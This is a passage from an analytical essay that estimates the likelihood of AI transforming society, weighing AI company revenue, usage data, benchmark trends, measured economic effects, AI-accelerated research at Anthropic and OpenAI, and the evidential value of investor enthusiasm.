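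Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, carried by Hindustan Times, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, The Standard).

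| Measure | Latest figure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | Over 1.2 billion | December 2026 | OpenAI statement |
| Paying ChatGPT users | Over 100 million | December 2026 | OpenAI statement |
| US firms using AI | 22% | July 2026 | Census Bureau survey |
| Anthropic run rate | About $81 billion | October 31, 2026 | Company filing with the SEC |
| Anthropic quarterly revenue | $16.96 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Company filing with the SEC |
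| OpenAI run rate | About $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI quarterly revenue | About $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's chief financial officer |

Anthropic's sales, unlike OpenAI's, exceeded its targets. In October 2025 Anthropic was targeting a 2026 revenue run rate of $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case, according to unnamed sources in Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). A year later its run rate was about three times the best case. A forecaster who discounted the target because companies exaggerate would have been badly wrong, although one company's result is little evidence of how often such discounting fails.

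### AI and other technologies at the same age

Generative AI spread quickly even compared with technologies that succeeded. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, though at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

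ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook six years, probably because it counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, rather than from 2004, when it started as a site for students. ChatGPT is faster on either count, but it had an easier start because billions of people already owned a phone and could try it for free.

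All of these comparisons are with successful technologies, so they help estimate only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Evidence for the denominator has to come from technologies that disappointed despite having buyers.

Prospect magazine describes several heralded technologies. Steve Jobs said the Segway, a self-balancing scooter, would be "as big a deal as the PC", but it ended up as a niche product for city tours and airport police. Virtual reality did better. Meta, which renamed itself after the virtual world it hoped to build, sold 20 million headsets between 2021 and 2023. That is a real market, but ChatGPT has 60 times as many weekly users as Meta sold headsets, and the sales figure includes headsets that are no longer used. Meta has since closed three of its virtual reality game studios. Home 3D printers also found buyers, mostly hobbyists, but never became ordinary household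 appliances.

Cryptocurrency is the most difficult case for anyone who cites AI's usage as evidence that it will transform society. It has attracted many owners and a lot of money, some of the currencies have kept their value, and, as Prospect says, they generally function as intended. Yet they have not transformed society, and high transaction costs ended the hope that they would replace ordinary small payments. A researcher could reasonably count cryptocurrency as a technology that was widely adopted and still disappointed. The best reason not to is that most owners hold it in the hope that its price will rise, while people who open ChatGPT every week are using it to do something. The test should therefore compare regular use, not ownership.

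AI also seems to have avoided the slump that many heralded technologies go through. Gartner's 2024 hype cycle showed generative AI entering the "trough of disillusionment". Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that a team at the University of the Basque Country and Esade, a Spanish business school, checked this against data on venture capital, new companies, website traffic, searches and media coverage, and found continued growth. Traffic dipped in mid-2023, possibly because students were on holiday, and then recovered. If that is right, The Economist's finding that six in ten technologies do not recover from disappointment doesn't yet apply to AI. However, venture capital and media coverage are weak evidence of success, because they measure enthusiasm, and technologies that later disappointed also attracted enthusiasm at their peak.

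A technology can reach a billion users and succeed at level 1 without reaching level 2. Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all reached a billion monthly users within five to eight years, PYMNTS reports. All four are level 1 successes, but few people would say that any of them changed as many industries as electricity did.

### How long fast growth lasts

Believers often extend the revenue curve into the future. Taking the outside view means looking at how other companies' sales developed after similar growth. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) offers a systematic way to do this. For each company, Theising finds past companies that resembled it in, for example, earlier sales growth and profit margins. He requires at least 20 similar cases and uses the spread of their sales growth over the following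 years as the forecast.

Theising tested the method on 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. Past sales growth was one of the more useful variables to match on, so fast growth is not pure luck. But he cites earlier research showing that sales growth is hard to predict and that forecasts of it tend to be too optimistic.

It is hard to find 20 companies to compare with Anthropic. In May 2025, when Anthropic's run rate had just reached $3 billion, Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech said he had looked at the listings of more than 200 software companies and had never seen such growth, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), a Romanian report. The data company Snowflake, for comparison, needed six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion. Theising's method matches companies by rank, so it could still produce a class for Anthropic, but the companies in it would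 probably have grown much more slowly.

Nobody can therefore calculate how often growth this fast has lasted, but it cannot last long. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, from $9 billion to $81 billion. Three more ninefold rises would take it to $59 trillion, roughly twice the output of the United States. Growth has already slowed. The run rate more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, when it passed $30 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) reports. It rose by only about a quarter between the end of July, when it was $65 billion, and the end of October. At that pace it would grow by about 140% in a year, which is still extraordinary for a company of that size.

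But levels 1 and 2 do not require the growth to continue. AI prices are falling, so revenue can stall while use keeps rising. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% at the end of July 2026. Customers would have to use five times as much of it for OpenAI to earn the same amount. Many businesses are also turning to cheaper open-source models, which add nothing to OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. The growth curve matters for forecasting Anthropic's share price, but forecasting level 2 mainly requires knowing whether firms in many industries keep using AI.

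### Free use and shallow use

More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, so comparing them with buyers of a headset that costs hundreds of dollars is unfair. Counting only paying users removes most of the unfairness and still leaves 100 million, five times the number of headsets Meta sold in three years. ChatGPT had only about 15.5 million paying users at the end of 2024, according to media estimates in IT之家's table.

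Businesses that spend little on AI may still use it often. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. Among those using AI, 73% relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month, but 63% used AI every day, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

The more damaging complaint is that most use is shallow. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* collects the evidence as it stood around the end of 2025. A survey by Bick and colleagues found that 12.1% of working-age American adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% a year later. Another survey, by Jon Hartley and colleagues, found that the share using it at work at all fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Klement's *High hopes* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 6,000 executives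 in four countries, in which 69% of companies used AI, but average use was 1.5 hours a week and only 7% reported more than five hours.

The Goldman Sachs survey points the same way. Of the owners it reached, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). (That 86% is nearly four times the Census Bureau's figure, which shows how much depends on whom one asks. Owners who sign up for business training are hardly typical.)

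Part of this evidence is out of date. The Mint article appeared before most of the 2026 growth in revenue, and the Census Bureau's series has since risen without a change in the survey question. Anthropic's filing also describes customers whose use is not shallow. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the past year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Anthropic's *net revenue retention*, which compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group of customers who had spent $100 now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. Companies rarely increase their spending that much on a product they are only trying out.

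Both sets of figures can be right. A minority of firms, many of which probably write software, use AI intensively, and a much larger group uses it for an hour or two a week. This is quite good evidence for level 1 but much weaker evidence for level 2, which requires deep use in many industries.

### Money from suppliers and prices below cost

Some of the money in the AI industry circulates between suppliers and their customers. When Anthropic went public, it raised an extra $26 billion from companies including Nvidia, Google and Advanced Micro Devices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. These companies make AI chips, and Google also rents out computing power, so part of their investment may come back to them as sales. If a chip maker funds its own customers, its revenue overstates outside demand for its products.

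The objection is strongest against chip sales figures. How far it applies to Anthropic's own revenue depends on who its customers are and where they get their money. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers accounted for about 25% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic did not name them, and many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Some customers are start-ups that sell coding tools built on Claude, Anthropic's model, and may be paying with investors' money.

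Even if all the money from the five largest customers was circular, the remaining 75% of the $33.24 billion would be about $25 billion, more than five times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Circular money could therefore explain some of the growth but not most of it, unless a large share of the smaller customers also depend on the same investors.

Prices below cost would be another reason for caution, because a company can increase sales by charging less than its product costs to make. This applied to Anthropic in the first half of 2025, when its spending on computing was 201% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. A year later it was 55%. Anthropic's filings show a net loss of $104 billion in nine months, but most of that comes from changes in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million in the first half of 2026 and $567 million in the third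 quarter, a total of $1.26 billion, or 3.8% of revenue. Prices about 4% higher would have covered that loss if customers had bought just as much.

OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal, and PYMNTS reports that it forecast a cash burn of $25 billion for 2026. It might have to raise its prices a good deal, and some of its current users would leave if it did. Anthropic's accounts show that at least one large AI business can nearly cover its operating costs at current prices, but they don't show what OpenAI's users would pay. Anthropic's position could also worsen, because it has committed to about $900 billion of spending, nearly all on computing, and would owe much of that even if demand fell.

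### The likelihood ratio at each level

For level 1, a reasonable bar is tens of millions of regular users, many of them paying, with the total still rising four years after the first mass-market product. Many technologies that eventually succeeded had not met this bar by then. Speech recognition took decades, and the first personal computers sold slowly. Perhaps 40% to 60% of the successes would pass. For the disappointments, 2% to 4% seems a fair estimate. Virtual reality and cryptocurrency arguably pass, but most of the failures on Gartner's lists and in the 1967 forecasts never had a mass market. No one has counted these cases, so the shares are judgements.

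The evidence from usage and revenue has a likelihood ratio between 10 (40% / 4%) and 30 (60% / 2%), which raises the probability of level 1 from a prior of 40% to between 87% and 95%. AI exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, which favours the upper half of the range. Users, adopting firms and revenue should count together as one piece of evidence with this ratio, because they largely measure the same thing.

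For level 2, the number of users hardly distinguishes technologies that changed many industries from those that were only popular, as the billion-user apps show. Use across many business functions and rapidly growing spending by firms are better signs, but the 1.5 hours a week and Anthropic's dependence on five customers weaken them. A ratio between 1 and 2 seems about right for the step from level 1 to level 2.

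With the invented figures used earlier for the three-level product, the probability of level 2 starts at 10% (40% for level 1 times 25% for the next step). If level 1 rises to 87% and the next step stays at 25%, level 2 rises to 22%. If level 1 rises to 95% and a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the next step to 40%, level 2 rises to 38%. The usage and revenue evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio between about 2.5 and 5.5 for level 2 as a whole.

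Hardly any of this evidence bears on the step from level 2 to level 3. Electricity, computers and the internet also had enormous numbers of users, yet trend growth in output per person in the leading economy never exceeded 3% a year. A likelihood ratio of 1 for this step leaves its probability at the earlier estimate of 5%. The probability of level 3 still rises from 0.5% to between 1.1% and 1.9%, but only because levels 1 and 2 have become more likely.

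A usage figure could be more informative about level 3 if it measured the automation of research. Anthropic's filing contains a figure that comes close. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. But writing code is only one step in AI research, and if Ramani and Wang are right, the steps that still need people will determine how fast the research goes.

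## What benchmark trends and small economic effects add

AI models have improved quickly on benchmarks for several years, while their measured effects on the economy remain small. People who expect AI to be transformative usually cite the benchmarks, while sceptics cite the small economic effects. Either side can have its facts right and still conclude too much from them.

### How fast the models are improving

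Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace for all models nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the early scores are uncertain. Recent scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current pace.

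METR's time horizons are easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
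| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last value is much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but it already described the larger set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. METR considers values above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

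On November 20, METR published results on a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 to 40 hours in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, which is a doubling every four months. This is only a rough check because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

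Scores on single tests have changed even more. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect model would still have scored 58%.

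SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, has faults that push scores both up and down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the test, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole test therefore has faulty checks, which lower scores.

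Even sound tests have no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, a steady gain of 14 points a year is a straight line on Epoch's scale but a sevenfold yearly increase on METR's. People who argue over whether AI is improving "exponentially" may therefore disagree only about which scale to use.

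### What a steady trend predicts

A forecaster can extend such trends with some confidence, because extrapolations from numbers came true three times as often as expert forecasts in Mullins's data. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of one work week would grow to about ten work weeks within a year. But such a forecast covers only performance on METR's tasks, and a claim about society requires at least two more steps, from tests to real work and from real work to wider effects.

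Naam argues that the first of these steps fails. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. He calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates based on ECI scores and METR's tests are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

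Part of this gap comes from the definitions. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam grants that an expert in the relevant field might need only a tenth as long. The 80% standard matters too. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on real work must therefore be around two or three hours. METR's work week, if it is a 50% horizon like its other headline figures, is 13 to 20 times as long. The difference between experts and generalists could account for most of that remaining gap.

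A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach the present test figure in under two years. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. OpenAI's own figures look better over a longer period and at a lower standard. From March to October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46%, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still making unpredictable mistakes on short ones.

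Tasks that require judgement are a further problem. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. That method is hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

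Steady improvement is also common among technologies that disappointed. Chess programs improved for decades until no person could beat them, but little changed outside chess. Virtual reality headsets kept getting better without attracting as many buyers as Meta hoped. Self-driving cars kept improving while all 27 resolved industry predictions about them turned out wrong.

Such cases limit the likelihood ratio. Even if every success improved steadily, the ratio would be only 1/*d*, where *d* is the share of disappointments that also did. The limit is therefore 3 if a third of the disappointments improved steadily, and 2 if half did. Nobody seems to have measured this share, but a third is probably too low for technologies that reached the market, since companies that keep selling a product usually keep improving it.

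The evidence also overlaps with usage and revenue, because better models are one reason people pay. For a forecaster who has already accounted for usage and revenue, a ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems about right for the step from level 1 to level 2.

A steady trend of improvement is almost no evidence that a technology will go from level 2 to level 3. General-purpose technologies by definition have room for improvement, so nearly all of them improved for a long time. The number of components on a computer chip grew exponentially for decades, but the computer still only reached level 2.

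### Measured effects on growth, jobs and software

The commentator Richard Hanania separates AI enthusiasts' prediction that AI will improve very fast from their prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly proved right. That success makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are. In a follow-up, *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he uses Naam's comparison to suggest that the graphs of AI ability may be misleading.

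National figures support him so far. Thompson pointed out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that AI cannot yet do all the work of any job that existed in 2022, including translation and customer support.

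The effects are easier to find in narrower groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is large for the people concerned, but it is compatible with a normal national unemployment rate because it affects one age group in some occupations. Firms may also have had reasons other than AI to hire fewer beginners.

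AI should have had its largest effect by now in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra releases may not have been worth much to users.

A bottleneck like the one in Ramani and Wang's example could explain the difference between 180% and 30%, since AI speeds up the coding but not the other work that a release needs. The two figures then give an estimate of how much of the work coding makes up. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Then:

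time per release = (1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8

A 30% rise in releases means that each release takes 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the time it took before. Solving for *s*, the share of the original time spent on coding, gives 36%. On this simple model, making coding instantaneous would raise releases by only 56%. The share would be larger if the typical increase in coding activity was smaller than 180%. The amount of code produced is also an imperfect measure of coding speed.

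Anyone who looks only for the predicted effects of AI may miss others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared. But AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. These social effects of a widely used technology would barely show up in output statistics.

### How much missing effects should lower the forecast

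The absence of visible growth is evidence against a large impact only to the extent that successful technologies would have produced some by the same age. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 80% of eventual successes and 98% of disappointments show no visible effect on growth four years after launch. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is 0.80/0.98, or 0.82, which lowers a probability of 14% to 12%. Suppose that the shares at year ten are 30% and 97%. The ratio is then 0.31, and the same 14% falls to 5%. (The second ratio already includes the first four years, so a forecaster at year ten should not multiply by both.)

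Visible growth at year four would be much stronger evidence in the other direction. On the same figures, 20% of successes and 2% of disappointments would show it, a ratio of 10, and the probability would rise from 14% to 62%. But someone who starts at 14% already expects, with a probability of about 95%, to see no effect at year four, so seeing none cannot change their forecast much.

Current usage suggests that 80% is a plausible figure for the successes. Executives in the survey Klement describes reported using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If each of those hours saved half an hour, a generous guess for casual use, firms would save 0.75 hours of a 40-hour week, or 1.9%. Spread over four years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to output, provided firms turned all the saved time into more production. Growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next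 for unrelated reasons, so AI could be on its way to level 2 without a discernible effect on national output by the end of 2026.

Hanania's question is a stronger challenge to people who expect a transformation within a few years. Suppose only half of the technologies that transformed society that quickly would show no effect at year four. The likelihood ratio is then 0.50/0.98, which lowers the 14% probability to 8%. They can avoid this reduction by allowing for a longer delay, but then they have to give up the early date.

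The lack of unusual growth so far matters least to people who think the decisive change will come only when AI can do every essential step of production and research. Ramani and Wang's example of buildings and think pieces implies that automating only some steps adds little. On that view, we should see ordinary growth now whether or not AI eventually reaches level 3, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The view is hard to test with output statistics because it predicts nothing unusual until late in the process, so its supporters need evidence from an earlier stage.

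### AI's part in AI research

The earliest sign would probably appear in AI research. Past general-purpose technologies raised output, but people still had to invent the improvements. If AI does a growing part of that work, better models speed up the research that produces their successors, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. It is the AI trend most relevant to level 3 because it could change how quickly new ideas arrive, not only how cheaply firms carry out existing tasks.

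Help from AI does not guarantee that progress will run away, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the next improvement takes a year and that every improvement makes research 50% faster:

- If each improvement is also 50% harder to find than the one before, every one takes a year, and progress stays steady.
- If each is only 20% harder, they take 1 year, 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on, and any number of them fits into five years.
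- If each is 80% harder, every one takes 20% longer than the last, and progress slows down although AI helps more and more.

A single measurement showing that AI has made research faster is consistent with all three cases, so the forecaster also needs to know whether the speed-up is growing.

The most detailed evidence comes from a METR study of Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their report on November 5, 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own version of the ECI showed a 1.9-times acceleration (95%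 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI but is very uncertain about that figure. People still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. The size of the effect surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

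METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant obstacle. This finding is relevant to whether improvements are getting harder to find. But METR's view of the obstacles changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of an intelligence explosion who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research,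 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The published data also allow other explanations. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may overstate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding on training, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

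Epoch's scores for released models from all companies don't establish whether progress has sped up. The highest score rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, the later rate could be anywhere from 13 to 23 points a year, so the pace may have stayed the same or nearly doubled. METR's estimate can show an acceleration that the public scores do not establish because its data include unreleased models. Even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI was doing the research. The pace also nearly doubled around April 2024, and Epoch connects that change with reasoning models and new training methods.

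The largest productivity estimates come from staff surveys, which are the weakest evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. If that were true of all research work, the company's progress would have sped up far more than twofold. METR gave these quick polls very little weight. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

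OpenAI's data show why large gains on some tasks can produce a modest gain overall. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

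A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides evidence that does not rely on company data. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised record. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR calculated that AI was cheaper than human researchers only for budgets up to somewhere between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The task is narrow, the estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better, but the result is still poor support for the idea that AI could already carry on such research alone.

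If AI reaches level 3 by improving itself, research speed should commonly double along the way. Evidence like METR's might well also appear if AI stops at level 2, because AI companies write a lot of code and the models are best at coding. If such evidence would have appeared by now in 90% of the self-improvement paths to level 3, and in 45% to 60% of the cases where AI stops at level 2, the likelihood ratio for the step from level 2 to level 3 is between 1.5 and 2. That would raise the 5% used earlier for this step to between 7% and 9.5%, and the redactions are a reason to favour the lower figure. A second doubling of the pace, without a matching rise in spending, would be much harder to explain if AI were going to stop at level 2.

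## Claims by investors, media, expert panels and AI developers

Usage, revenue and test scores are direct evidence about AI. Confident statements about AI from investors, journalists, researchers and developers are also evidence, but their strength depends on how the same kinds of people talked about technologies that later disappointed.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

Besides its hit rate, the share of later successes that it heralded, a source has a *false-alarm rate*, the share of later disappointments that it heralded. When the source heralds a new technology, the likelihood ratio is:

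hit rate / false-alarm rate

Suppose a magazine heralds 90% of the technologies that succeed and 30% of those that disappoint. If 10 of 100 technologies succeed, it heralds 9 of them and 27 of the 90 that disappoint. Of its 36 picks, 25% succeed, compared with 10% of all the technologies. Its praise therefore triples the odds of success, from 1:9 to 1:3, and can be useful evidence even though three-quarters of its picks disappoint.

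The magazine's silence would be even more informative than its praise. It ignored 10% of the successes and 70% of the disappointments, a ratio of 1/7, so a technology it ignores has only a 1.6% chance of success. If a magazine heralds everything, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the ratio is 1 and its praise provides no evidence.

Hardly anyone has measured both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of a real source. Researchers usually take a list of predictions and count how many came true, which gives a realization rate. To get a hit rate, they would also need to count the successes the source missed. To get a false-alarm rate, they would need to count the disappointing technologies the source ignored, and people tend to forget those technologies.

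The base rate for heralded technologies comes from technologies that were all praised. A forecaster who starts from it should raise their estimate because of one more enthusiast only if enthusiasts of that kind were more likely to praise technologies that later succeeded than ones that failed.

### What a stake implies about probability

In 2001 the venture capitalist John Doerr put $38 million into the Segway and said it might be bigger than the internet. His firm, Kleiner Perkins, had backed Amazon, and Prospect reports that the Segway investment was the firm's largest in any company up to then. Doerr was wrong despite his good record and the large sum at stake.

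The investment could still have been reasonable. A bet with a 5% chance of returning a hundred times the stake, and otherwise nothing, returns five times the stake on average, or $190 million on a stake of $38 million. The bet would break even with a 1% chance of success, so when a sensible investor makes it, we can infer only that they think success is more than 1% likely. If Doerr expected a thousandfold return from a second internet, any chance of success above 0.1% would have justified the investment.

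An investor's backing can nevertheless be good evidence. Suppose one in 200 start-ups becomes very large, compared with one in 20 of those that a certain firm backs. The odds are then more than ten times higher for a start-up the firm backs, but it still has a 95% chance of not becoming very large.

Investors' statements are weaker evidence than their investments. Doerr had invested in the Segway, and Prospect points out that if he had been right, people would have considered him a seer. He had little to lose if he was wrong, because venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few great successes to cover the losses. People who gain from hits and lose little from false alarms will herald technologies freely, so their false-alarm rate is probably high.

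The same reasoning applies to the valuations of AI companies. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, which is 20 times the yearly profit they expect from it on average. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores how long the profits take to arrive.) Investors could pay that price for any of these reasons:

- They are sure that the company will earn $50 billion a year in an economy much like today's.
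- They see a 5% chance that it will earn $1 trillion a year in a transformed economy, and expect it to earn nothing otherwise.
- They see a 2% chance of the $1 trillion and a 98% chance of about $31 billion.

The price is therefore compatible with any probability of level 3 from zero to 5%. If competition would leave the company only $250 billion a year in a transformed economy, the upper limit rises to 20%. A share price reflects the profits a company can keep, while level 3 concerns the effects on everyone. Most of the gains could go to customers.

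Spending on AI is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, are 11 times its annualized revenue in October 2026. They show that its managers expect sales to grow a lot. But if sales grew several times over and then levelled off, Anthropic could pay for the computing even if the world economy grew no faster than before. Its managers may also think the risk of falling behind a rival justifies spending that would otherwise look excessive.

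### Bubbles and crashes

People who call AI a bubble often mean both that share prices will collapse and that the technology will disappoint. History gives good reason to separate the two claims. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch examined which of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 had set off speculation. They then tested their explanation on 30 later technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays, only some of which had bubbles.

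They found four things that make a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about who will profit from the technology, and how
- "pure plays", which are companies that depend on that one technology and whose shares investors can buy
- stories that lead investors to similar beliefs about the technology's future
- an influx of inexperienced investors

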